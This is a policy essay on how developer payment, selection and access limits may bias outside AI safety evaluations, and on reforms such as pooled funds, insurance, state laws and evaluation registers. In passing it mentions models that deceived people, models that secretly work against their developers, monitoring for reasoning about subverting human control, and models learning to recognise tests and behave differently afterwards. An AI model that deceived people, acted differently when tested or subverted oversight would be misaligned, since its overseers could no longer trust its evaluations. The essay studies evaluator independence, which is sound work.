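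In one version, the evaluator becomes a business that depends on the companies it scores. Each company can pay to submit several attempts at a benchmark, and only the best one counts. Paying companies also get early information about how the evaluator will score new benchmarks. Companies with a rich parent company receive extra money for submissions.

Dave and colleagues compared this version with an ordinary market in 30 runs where the companies' decisions followed fixed rules and two where language models made the decisions. The main outcome was market concentration, measured as the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares, so a monopoly scores 1.

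With fixed rules, concentration rose by 0.041 when the evaluator sold its services, but a difference that large could easily occur by chance (p ≈ 0.20). With language models, concentration fell by an average of 0.029. Dave and colleagues say that neither effect is established. In both language-model runs, published scores also moved slightly further above what customers experienced, by about 0.01. Best-of-many selection would be expected to produce a shift in this direction, but two runs are too few to estimate its size reliably.

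Even a clear result would not have answered the question about commissioned safety evaluations. Any score inflation in the simulation comes from the evaluator selling extra attempts and early information, not from softening scores to keep a client. The simulated readers are customers looking for a good product, and nobody has to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Dave and colleagues present the work as a source of hypotheses and say it does not predict any real market.

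### Whether a direct test is feasible

Suppose 80% of commissioned evaluations and 60% of invited ones are favourable. The ratio, 1.33, is almost the same as the one in the 2017 Cochrane review of drug studies. Researchers would need about 82 evaluations in each group, or 164 in total, to meet the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level.

The 166 or so outside evaluations in the ICML mapping would be just enough to give the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if they were split evenly between paid and unpaid. But they came from only a few organisations, and evaluations by the same organisation tend to be similar. If 15 organisations did about 11 each, with a modest correlation of 0.2 between evaluations by the same organisation, the 166 evaluations would provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. The chance of detecting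 the difference would then fall to a little over a third, and restoring it to 80% would take nearly 250 evaluations in each group.

If METR's findings differed from a paid evaluator's, the cause could be payment or differences in the two organisations' methods, staff and beliefs about AI. More evaluations from the same organisations would not show which. To isolate the effect of payment, researchers would need many paid and unpaid organisations, or some that work both with and without a fee. They would also need to know who was paid, which the published accounts often leave unclear.

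Selective publication could make even a large study misleading. In the example of 100 commissioned evaluations, 60% were favourable, but 82% of the published ones were. If invited evaluators also reached favourable findings 60% of the time and published everything, the published findings would differ by 22 percentage points. Readers would probably blame the paid evaluators, even though developers had created the whole gap by choosing what to publish. Researchers could distinguish evaluator bias from selective publication only if they had a list of every evaluation that developers had started, including those the developers never cited.

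Comparing evaluations of the same model would be more efficient. A paid team and an unpaid team could each test it for the same danger, with the same access and time. Suppose the teams disagree on 24% of models, with only the paid team reporting a favourable finding on 22% and only the unpaid team doing so on 2%. Then about 45 models would be enough. That is fewer than the 75 system cards in the ICML mapping, but each model would need two full evaluations before release, when developers already give evaluators very little time.

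An experiment like the one on forensic experts would be easier to arrange. Researchers could give every participant the same test results, logs and company statements, tell a random half that the developer had hired them and the other half that a neutral body had, and ask them all to rate how dangerous the model is. They would need about 200 people to detect a shift of 0.4 standard deviations in the ratings, which is about half the largest gap between opposing forensic experts. There are too few specialist evaluators for that, so most participants would have to come from machine learning or security more broadly.

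Such an experiment could show whether people judge the same evidence more favourably when they think a developer is their client. It would not capture an evaluator's fear of losing access to the developer's next model, because participants would not depend on that access.

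## How far the comparison with alcohol research holds

Golder and McCambridge recommended interviewing researchers about their dealings with the alcohol industry, and expected the answers to be useful in many other fields. Their count of reviews is harder to apply elsewhere, because it depends on who wrote the reviews and which diseases they chose. Alcohol research can therefore help predict bias in AI evaluation only if the alcohol industry's ways of influencing research also exist there.

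### Six routes of influence

The alcohol records document influence at six stages. Influence at all six also exists to some degree in AI evaluation, and an evaluator can't eliminate it at any stage just by refusing a fee.

| Route | Present in AI evaluation? | Compared with alcohol research |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Yes | Similar, but less one-sided |
| Choice of evaluator | Yes | Developers choose openly; no evidence that they prefer lenient evaluators |
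| Design | Yes, through access and time | Stronger than for reviews |
| Outcomes | Partly | Developers set the thresholds, but some claims are public in advance |
| Publication | Yes, in written agreements | Stronger than for reviews, and easier to see |
| Use | Partly | More evidence of ignored warnings than of misused good news |

An industry can benefit from sound research that draws attention away from its product. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) gives the example of tobacco companies promoting research on asbestos and lung cancer, a real danger that they did not cause. Something similar may have happened when Google, Facebook and Twitter supported studies of labels that discourage people from sharing bad content. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that researchers with industry ties were less likely to study the effects of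 a platform as a whole.

AI developers also choose the questions. Apollo Research's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated Apollo's assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). But that assignment concerns whether models secretly work against their developers. Evidence that they do would be among the most damaging things an evaluator could find, much as evidence linking beer to breast cancer would be damaging to a brewer that had funded the study.

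Developers choose their evaluators too, but there is no evidence that they look for lenient ones. OpenAI picked Apollo after Apollo had reported that two OpenAI models deceived people. Mowshowitz, who criticises the limits of OpenAI's programme, considers all four of its assessors credible.

Personal ties are less reassuring. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that one of the people who assessed Anthropic for METR was in talks about a job there. A METR staff member who had left OpenAI also worked on a report that covered OpenAI. Such ties need not make an evaluator lenient, since former employees know where to look for problems and some leave because they are unhappy with the company. Still, McCambridge, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *The emperor has no clothes*, cite alcohol researchers who described lasting effects of industry grants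 received early in their careers, even when the grants had "no strings attached".

Developers have more power over the design of an evaluation than alcohol companies have over a review. A reviewer can read published studies without an alcohol company's permission, but an evaluator can study an unreleased model only for as long as the developer allows. EconoTimes reports that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, said the limits on Apollo's access could prevent it from reaching a definite finding. If that happens, the public will have only OpenAI's assurances.

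The cancelled alcohol trial left cancer out of its main outcomes. The nearest equivalent in AI is the developer's safety framework, which sets the level at which a capability counts as dangerous. An evaluator can measure a capability correctly and still report a favourable finding because the developer set the threshold too high. The agreement between Apollo and OpenAI offers some protection because it lists in advance four claims for Apollo to check, so readers will be able to tell if the final reports omit one. One of the claims is that monitoring could detect a model's reasoning about subverting human control.

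The developers' influence is clearest in publication. No document shows an alcohol company editing any of the 14 industry-linked reviews, whereas several AI developers have a written right to redact evaluators' reports. The developers also allow some protection against misuse of that right. For example, if Transluce objects to a redaction, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

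Companies' use of the findings is harder to compare. McCambridge and Mialon (2018), in *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, describe a study of the alcohol industry's submissions to a Scottish government consultation. The submissions misrepresented strong evidence and promoted weak evidence. In AI, the best evidence is about how developers respond to unfavourable findings. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response that the company had linked to the finding.

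Some of those companies may have fixed the problem without saying so, or without crediting the evaluator. The Belfer count therefore includes only the few responses the public can confirm, and the true response rate could be much higher. Unfavourable findings can also have effects outside a developer's control. METR's November report on Anthropic led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR.

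### Differences that change the prediction

Bias should be easier to expose in AI safety evaluations than in alcohol research. Researchers have argued about light drinking for 50 years, partly because a large study takes years to repeat. An AI test can take days to repeat on the same model, and a second team that gets the model to show a dangerous ability proves that the first team missed it.

A second team often can't test the same model. Epoch AI's retest of o3, for instance, used a different version from the one OpenAI had tested. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat a test on a model that the company uses only internally. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that legal protection for outside evaluators would increase transparency. Such protection would help people who test public products, but it would not by itself give them access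 to anything else.

Another difference is that a developer can retrain a model when an evaluation finds a risk, whereas a brewer can't do the same to remove the cancer risk from beer. Suppose one group of evaluators tests early versions of 100 models and finds the risk low for 60. The developers fix 20 of the other 40, and a second group, paid by the developers, tests the final versions and finds the risk low for 80. The paid group is 1.33 times as likely to report a favourable finding, about the same ratio as in the drug studies, even though every report from both groups is correct.

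However, a model that passes a test after a fix may still have the problem. If the developer kept training it until it passed, it may have learned to recognise the test and, as Apollo Research (2026) warns, behave differently afterwards.

The direction of bias is also less certain in AI, because a high score for hacking or research ability can attract customers and investors. Some evaluators also have ties to a competitor of the developer they assess. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, the year before Goodfire became one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire has a financial link to a company that could benefit from unfavourable findings about OpenAI. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire's work. Two American heart associations let a panel member with a tie to a competing drug's maker join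 the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

The last difference is that a weak test for dangerous abilities usually errs in the developer's favour, even when nobody wants it to, because the result looks the same whether the test missed an ability or the model lacks it. A small or careless alcohol study can miss a benefit as easily as a harm. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a test result is a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on similar questions, but it might do better on real tasks with fewer constraints.

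According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, outside evaluators, including METR and the US government's testing centre, lack the time and access to test models rigorously. Commissioned evaluations could therefore be too favourable on average even if payment had no effect on the evaluators' judgement. Comparing them with unpaid, invited evaluations might not reveal the problem, because those evaluators have the same short deadlines.

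### Three views of evaluators chosen by developers

Critics of the present arrangements object mainly to developers choosing their own assessors. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, applies this objection to independent verification organisations (IVOs). Connecticut's pilot will allow the state to approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court. A bill in Congress would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. Under both schemes, developers would typically choose and pay the IVO that certifies them, so an IVO could lose business by keeping its standards high.

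Gyges is more critical of METR, arguing that it cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, is far too small, and has no powers that Anthropic can't take away.

The critics are right about the incentive, but its existence does not show how much the findings will change. Auditors chosen and paid by factories in Gujarat often filed false reports, while bond ratings rose only slightly when issuers began to pay. The IVO schemes resemble the Gujarat audits more than METR's work does, because a certificate has legal value and several firms would compete to issue it. METR issues no certificates. It also went on to report that Anthropic's public account understated how fast AI was speeding up its research, which is evidence against the idea that METR's ties make it useless. Gyges's point about power is stronger, because METR can criticise a release but has no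 authority to stop it.

A more favourable view is that paid or invited work can be sound if the terms are right. OpenAI says its fees never depend on the results, Anthropic opposes financial dependence, and METR takes no fee. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes further. It says embedded evaluators should have full editorial control, should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, and should have no other significant business with them.

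This view is weakest where developers and evaluators don't meet the conditions or the conditions miss something important. Accenture, for instance, is a major customer of Anthropic, so it would probably not meet the condition on other business. Bak-Coleman found that the employment question in AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluation, covers only the developer's current employees. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

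AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which on a fair reading covers a job offer. METR disclosed its evaluator's talks about a job even though the answer to the specific question was "No". But disclosure does not remove the incentive, and Bak-Coleman argues that the standard can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. In Gujarat, written rules for auditors had little effect until someone re-measured the pollution.

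Others put more emphasis on access and methods than on money. Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, and that others depend on the company's procedures, which a test of the model alone would not reveal. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the further problem of ensuring that such access produces useful results.

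Apollo is right that an independent evaluator who sees too little will miss things. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, likewise consider information and skill alongside conflicts of interest when deciding who should design a test. But the developer's influence matters no less when access is better, because the developer grants that access. The Gujarat auditors had access and a standard method, and they still reported false figures. An evaluator who spends months inside a company also has more to lose if the company ends the arrangement.

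Apollo Research writes that outside assessment of how developers train models works only if it becomes the norm, "rather than a one-off arrangement with a single cooperative developer". That would partly address evaluators' dependence on developers, because an evaluator with many clients could more easily withstand losing one. Dependence on access also did not stop Apollo from complaining publicly about OpenAI's restrictions while the pilot was under way.

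### How much to discount a favourable report

Kalkar and colleagues call for research on how conflicts of interest affect AI evaluators' judgement. Without that research, nobody can say how often commissioned evaluators judge a dangerous model safe. Hypothetical figures can still show how a reader should adjust for possible leniency.

Suppose 100 of 200 models are low-risk, so before reading any report, a reader should think a particular model has a 50% chance of being low-risk. An independent evaluator reports "low risk" for 90 of the low-risk models and mistakenly for 20 of the others. Of these 110 favourable reports, 90 are correct, so a favourable report should raise the reader's confidence that a model is low-risk from 50% to 82%.

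A lenient evaluator reports "low risk" for 95 of the low-risk models and 50 of the others. Of its 145 favourable reports, 95 are correct. Each report is therefore weaker evidence, but it should still raise confidence that the model is low-risk, to 66%.

| Invented example | "Low risk" when true | "Low risk" when false | Confidence that risk is low after a favourable report | After an unfavourable report |
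|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluator | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Lenient evaluator | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |

Unlike a favourable report, an unfavourable one is slightly stronger evidence when it comes from the lenient evaluator, which rarely raises false alarms because it is inclined to clear models. The independent evaluator gives 90 unfavourable reports, 10 of them about models whose risk is low. The lenient evaluator gives 55, of which 5 are false alarms. Distrust of METR's ties to Anthropic is therefore no reason to dismiss METR's criticisms of the company.

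The same arithmetic shows why readers can't use a sponsorship effect alone to decide how much to discount a report. The lenient evaluator gives 145 favourable reports and the independent one gives 110, a ratio of 1.32. Suppose instead that the commissioned evaluator is just as strict as the independent one, but developers commission evaluations mainly for models they have already made safe. If 150 of its 200 models are low-risk, it will correctly clear 135 and mistakenly clear 10, which is again 145 favourable reports. Researchers who counted only favourable findings would get the same ratio in both cases, but 66% of the commissioned evaluator's favourable reports would be correct in the first case and 93% in the second.

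The discount also does not depend on why an evaluator misses dangers. An honest team with only two weeks of access might also clear half of the dangerous models, and the same 66% would then apply to its favourable reports. With more time, that team might clear fewer dangerous models, but changing who pays would make no difference.

If two lenient evaluators separately clear the same model, confidence in it rises to 78%, which is still below the 82% from one independent report. The 78% figure holds only if their mistakes are unrelated. Two teams with the same restricted access would tend to miss the same dangers, so their agreement would add less confidence.

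All these figures are based on the assumption that a lenient evaluation understates danger. Readers need to know which result the developer wanted before they can tell whether to discount the high scores or the low ones.

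## Funding arrangements that separate the payer from the evaluator

A developer can influence an outside evaluator by paying it, choosing it, deciding what it examines or ending its work. A reform that removes one of these powers can leave the other three in place. For instance, METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but Anthropic chose METR and can withdraw its access.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sets the scope | Who can end the relationship |
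|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer-pays with conflict rules | The developer | The developer | The developer, or a law | The developer |
| Philanthropic funding | A foundation | The developer, by granting access | The evaluator and developer, by negotiation | The developer or the foundation |
| Government testing | Taxpayers | The government | The government, within the access it has | The government, and the developer if access is voluntary |
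| Pooled fund | All assessed companies, through a compulsory fee | An independent committee | The evaluator, in a plan that an oversight body reviews | The oversight body or fund administrator |
| Liability insurance | The insurer, out of developers' premiums | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer, or a developer that changes insurer |

Brundage and colleagues say that evidence on alternatives to company payment is limited. They recommend research rather than any particular arrangement, but think payment by insurers or regulators deserves special attention. The Gujarat experiment, in which a central pool paid randomly assigned auditors, most closely resembles the pooled fund.

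### Developers pay, but under conflict rules

The cheapest reform lets developers keep hiring and paying their evaluators but bans the most obvious conflicts of interest. Typical rules forbid evaluators from owning shares in the company or accepting fees that depend on the result. Kalkar and colleagues would also stop evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess. Their model is the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars accountants from selling certain other services to companies they audit. A rule like this would have covered the Gujarat auditors who sold consulting to factories, but probably not Accenture, whose known tie to Anthropic is as a customer.

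Conflict-of-interest rules don't stop a developer from choosing the evaluator most likely to clear its model. Suppose five licensed evaluators are all honest, and each has an independent 30% chance of clearing a borderline model. If a regulator assigns one at random, the model has a 30% chance of passing. If the developer can work out in advance which evaluators would clear the model and pick one of them, the chance rises to 83%, because only one of the five needs to clear it. Kalkar and colleagues describe similar behaviour before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency would go to another.

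A regulator could stop developers from rewarding lenient evaluators with more work by choosing the evaluator itself, even if the developer still pays. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can require an independent expert review of a firm it regulates, and the firm pays even if the authority appoints the reviewer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest copying this arrangement for extra assessments of AI systems, but it could also work for routine ones. The evaluator would still know which developer was paying.

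### Foundations and governments as payers

Philanthropic funding frees an evaluator from needing developers' fees. It does not free the evaluator from needing their permission to test unreleased models.

Thurnherr and colleagues compare ways to fund the development of new tests, and the same considerations apply to running tests. They think grants encourage experimental work and allow several teams to repeat one another's tests. The drawbacks are weaker quality control and less accountability to the public. A foundation that awards grants may also have its own interests, as METR's critics say of funders who hold Anthropic shares.

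Government testers don't need repeat business from developers, and they can use classified information about weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest example. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues reported that it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, compared with 21 to 50 people at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had far fewer resources.

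Loss of expertise is one drawback of relying on governments. Thurnherr and colleagues say that public agencies tend to be cautious with taxpayers' money and slow to build skills in new fields, while private firms often attract the specialists. Kalkar and colleagues add that public bodies may face salary caps, which would make it much harder to compete with developers for the same people.

The other drawback of government funding is political control. The official who commissioned the US government's alcohol study said that health officials had asked him to kill it. A government that wants its AI companies to lead the world could also have a reason to suppress an alarming evaluation.

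Stein and colleagues, cited by Thurnherr and colleagues, compared nine auditing systems. They found that public bodies tend to be more involved where risks are high and information is sensitive, but that too much public involvement might make a system less efficient. The comparison describes how other industries divide the work but does not establish that government assessors are more accurate.

### The pooled fund, step by step

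The most detailed plan for separating developers from their evaluators comes from Kalkar and colleagues. It would apply to IVOs, the licensed verification organisations, and has five steps:

1. A law requires companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee depends on the expected workload, including how much the models change and how complex the assessment is.
2. A separate fund administrator collects and holds the money. It sits within the body that decides which IVOs are qualified but has its own governance, in which neither companies nor IVOs take part. A publicly accountable body approves its budget and fees.
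3. Qualified IVOs bid for each job with a written plan that sets out the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee with fixed terms and conflict rules checks each plan's technical quality, and compares prices only among the adequate ones.
4. The administrator assigns the job under the committee's oversight, using rotation or competition if several IVOs qualify. The company can object if it documents a conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications, but it can't choose the replacement.
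5. The administrator pays the IVO as it reaches agreed milestones, such as delivering its evidence and final assessment. Payment depends on whether certified evaluators did the work and followed the plan. An IVO earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

A developer could still refuse to give information to an evaluator that it neither chose nor paid. Under the plan, an arbitration authority would settle such disputes with binding decisions. If an IVO still lacked the information it needed, it could report that the evidence was insufficient, so the developer would not pass by withholding information.

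The plan also sets aside a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The reserve matters because the threat of independent re-checks was part of the Gujarat reform. But the plan's payment rule is weaker than Gujarat's, which from the second year paid auditors more if their readings matched the re-checks. Under the AI plan, an IVO that carefully followed a mediocre evaluation plan would get its full fee. Its accuracy would affect its income only later, when quality reviews influenced who got the next job.

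Bidding is also riskier than random assignment. An IVO would need to please the committee instead of the developer, so its independence would depend on who appointed the committee and what its members wanted. All four people who wrote the plan are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and a compulsory fee would bring a lot of money into their field. The field's interests deserve the same scrutiny as the developers', though they are no reason to reject the plan.

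Money should not be the main obstacle. A bill in Congress sets the threshold for its top tier at $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. If five developers each spent that much, a 1% levy would raise about $170 million a year, roughly twice the UK institute's budget.

Finding enough evaluators would be harder. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people focused on the safety of the most advanced AI. Rotation is of little use if only one or two organisations can test a model for a particular danger. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would leave even fewer to choose from, because many evaluators have worked at developers or know people there. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the fund on training and new entrants, but this will take years, and most of the institutions in their plan don't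 exist yet.

### Models from accounting and air pollution

The plan's compulsory fee is based on the one charged by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a US nonprofit that oversees the auditors of public companies. Public companies and broker-dealers must pay the PCAOB's fees or face legal action. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the PCAOB.

But the PCAOB's fees pay only for oversight. American public companies still hire and pay their own auditors, and the PCAOB then inspects parts of selected audits. It is a good precedent for collecting a levy and re-checking auditors' work, but not for assigning auditors to companies. Brundage and colleagues also want a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. Policymakers could create one even if developers kept paying their evaluators.

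The Health Effects Institute is closer to a true pooled fund. It pays for research on the health effects of air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the worldwide motor vehicle industry. Its research and review committees judge projects independently of the sponsors and of each other. A regulator and an industry often want different answers, so joint funding gives researchers less reason to favour either. By contrast, each industry-funded review of artificial sweeteners had a sponsor on only one side.

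The institute's studies of how exhaust fumes affect the lungs concern every carmaker, so no single company has much more to lose than its competitors. An AI safety evaluation, however, concerns one developer's model, perhaps weeks before its release, and that developer would have a much stronger motive to pressure the evaluator.

Kalkar and colleagues explain how the PCAOB and the institute raise their money, but offer no evidence that either body has made findings more accurate. Testing this for the PCAOB would mean comparing the rates of serious accounting errors at similar companies with and without its inspections. For the institute, it would mean comparing the results of its studies with those of company-funded studies on the same pollutant. Until someone applies such evidence to AI, the case for copying these bodies rests on their design rather than their record.

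Voluntary pools are weaker because their members can leave. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, through a trust that began with $130 million for six years. Meta cannot take that money back, but it decides whether to make the further payments the board needs to continue. The trustees must agree before anyone ends a board member's contract. This rule is worth copying for AI evaluators because it would make it harder for a developer to drop one after a harsh report.

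### Making an insurer bear the loss

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to letting developers hire IVOs. An insurer that underestimates a model's danger charges too little and loses money when something goes wrong, so it should want an accurate evaluation, even though the developer's premiums pay for it.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, which its insurer must cover in full. The insurer should expect to pay out an average of $10 million a year. If a lenient evaluator convinces it that the chance is only 0.1%, it might charge $1 million a year plus its costs, and lose an average of $9 million a year. Paying several million dollars for a better evaluation would then be worthwhile.

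The main objection is that this incentive is weakest for rare disasters, which AI safety evaluations are mostly about. The insurer in the example has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, so its mistake could easily go unnoticed. A car insurer, by comparison, receives enough claims every year to find out quickly if its prices are wrong.

The losses could also be too large for any insurer to pay. If a catastrophe does $100 billion of damage and the policy covers $1 billion, the insurer bears 1% of the loss and has little reason to care about the rest. Raising the minimum coverage would help, but few insurers may be willing to offer that much. Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers have asked governments to decide whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies, which suggests that some would rather not cover them.

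Insurers also care only about harm that could lead to a successful claim. They may therefore be good at checking for common, traceable failures, such as a model deleting customers' data, but bad at judging whether a model could help start a pandemic. I think the proposal is promising for the first kind of risk but unconvincing as the main safeguard against the second.

### What the laws and accords require

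American lawmakers have moved quickly on outside evaluation, but so far they have mostly chosen issuer-pays arrangements with conflict-of-interest rules. The three state laws in the table and the federal bill all leave the choice of evaluator to the developer.

| Measure | Is an outside assessment compulsory? | Who chooses the assessor? | Payment rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | The developer, if it wants an assessment | Reasonable market rates, not tied to results |
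| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 for large developers | The developer | The developer may pay, but not according to results |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No, it creates a pilot scheme | Typically the developer, from up to five approved IVOs | Typically the developer pays |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (not yet law) | Yes, a yearly audit for large developers and continuing IVO assessment for the largest | The developer, though an IVO needs a federal licence | Audit fees can't depend on results; regulators would write the conflict rules for IVOs |

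California's law (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set the criteria for IVOs by 2028. An IVO must be operationally independent of the company it assesses and free from its control. The rule on "reasonable market rates" could stop a developer from buying goodwill with an excessive fee, but it does not guarantee that the fee covers the work. In Gujarat, the market rate was well below the cost of a proper audit.

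An earlier version of SB 813 would have given a developer with a certified model a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Under the final version, an audit is relevant evidence in court but does not decide the case. This makes a certificate less valuable, which should reduce the temptation to look for one that is easy to get. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. CIO Dive reports that the registry will have standards for auditors' independence.

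Illinois is the only state to require an independent audit of large developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to companies with annual revenues above $500 million and bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether it would disqualify an auditor that is also a major customer of the developer.

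The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including by following its own published safety framework, and whether the developer's internal controls work. The auditor does not have to test how dangerous a model is, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass the audit by keeping to them.

Critics questioned whether the Illinois bill made clear who could carry out the audits. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the state senate's Republican leader, John Curran, saw nothing to stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. Lawmakers then clarified the qualifications, and the final Act requires demonstrated competence and experience working with AI safety specialists. In Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the lawmaker Daniel Didech argued that small specialist firms and large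 accounting firms could do the audits. That is plausible for checking whether a company follows its own rules, which is much closer to ordinary auditing than testing a model for biological dangers is.

AI Frontiers expects developers to choose and pay the IVOs in Connecticut's pilot. The pilot must undergo an outside evaluation (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), which could supply some of the missing evidence on how payment affects AI assessments if it compares the IVOs' findings with independent re-checks.

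The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further than the state laws by requiring the largest developers to retain a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the threshold as more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

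An IVO would have to judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This judgement leaves a lot of room for opinion, and forensic experts' scores shifted further towards the side that hired them when the test was more subjective. The bill does not stop a developer from replacing an IVO it finds too strict, although regulators might add a rule against this.

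The bill has two safeguards against leniency. A new official in the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, much as the colleges re-measured pollution in Gujarat. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer had failed to act. It would therefore have a strong reason to report problems if it expected someone to discover the ones it missed.

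However, the bill would protect a licensed IVO from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The exception is death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This is nearly the opposite of the insurance proposal, because an organisation that carelessly misjudged the risk would pay nothing. Immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, but it makes the extra assessments and the threat to the licence more important.

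If Congress passes the bill, it would also override state rules on outside audits, including the Illinois requirement. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry.

Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign and follow it are presumed to comply with the EU AI Act. Brundage and colleagues report that signatories must undergo independent outside evaluation, at least if they can find qualified assessors. Developers are therefore responsible for finding assessors, and the shortage of evaluators could excuse them from the requirement. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed.

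The White House Accord is also voluntary. Kalkar and colleagues say that leading developers and the Trump administration have used it to endorse self-regulation, in which developers choose and pay their own assessors. A developer can therefore look for a lenient assessor.

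## Review designs that limit selective testing and reporting

Most of the new laws and accords let developers choose and pay their evaluators. Rules about how evaluators plan, run and report tests can still make distorted results harder to produce or easier to spot. The rule with the most evidence behind it comes from medicine, where researchers register a trial in a public database before they publish it and have to name a primary outcome, the measure that will decide whether the treatment worked.

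### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

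Registration could have this effect because researchers measure many outcomes in a trial. If they test a useless drug and measure 20 unrelated outcomes, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant benefit by luck. Researchers who have not committed to a main outcome in advance can then present that one as the main result. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%), which is close to the earlier rate.

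Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60% before 2000, 64% after), so a shift towards comparing new drugs with effective older ones is an unlikely cause. Nearly all the trials tested treatments that earlier studies had already supported, which makes it unlikely that companies had run out of good drugs. Two explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

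About half of the earlier trials judged success by an intermediate measure, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with four of the 25 later ones. This change does not explain the drop in favourable results, which also occurred among trials whose main outcome was death or an event such as a heart attack or stroke. Of these, seven of the 14 earlier trials found a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

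The main weakness is that registration and publication date coincide exactly, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Twelve of the 25 trials were also registered only after they began, since they had received their first funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show causation. I would treat their result as fair evidence that naming the outcome in advance reduces favourable findings, but it is a poor guide to the size of the reduction.

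Companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, and 21 of those 23 found no benefit, which is encouraging for arrangements in which industry still pays. But a public institute was the main funder and closely supervised most of the trials, so the result may not apply to studies that a company runs alone.

### A register of AI evaluations

An equivalent register for AI would list every outside evaluation when it begins, whether or not anyone later publishes the result. Each entry would fix several things that a developer or evaluator could otherwise change after seeing the score.

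| Entry made before testing | What readers could then detect |
|---|---|
| Evaluator, developer and source of funds | Repeated hiring of the same evaluator |
| Exact version of the model | A result from one version presented as if it applied to another |
| Question and method | A switch to an easier test |
| Threshold for a favourable finding | A threshold that moved after the score came in |
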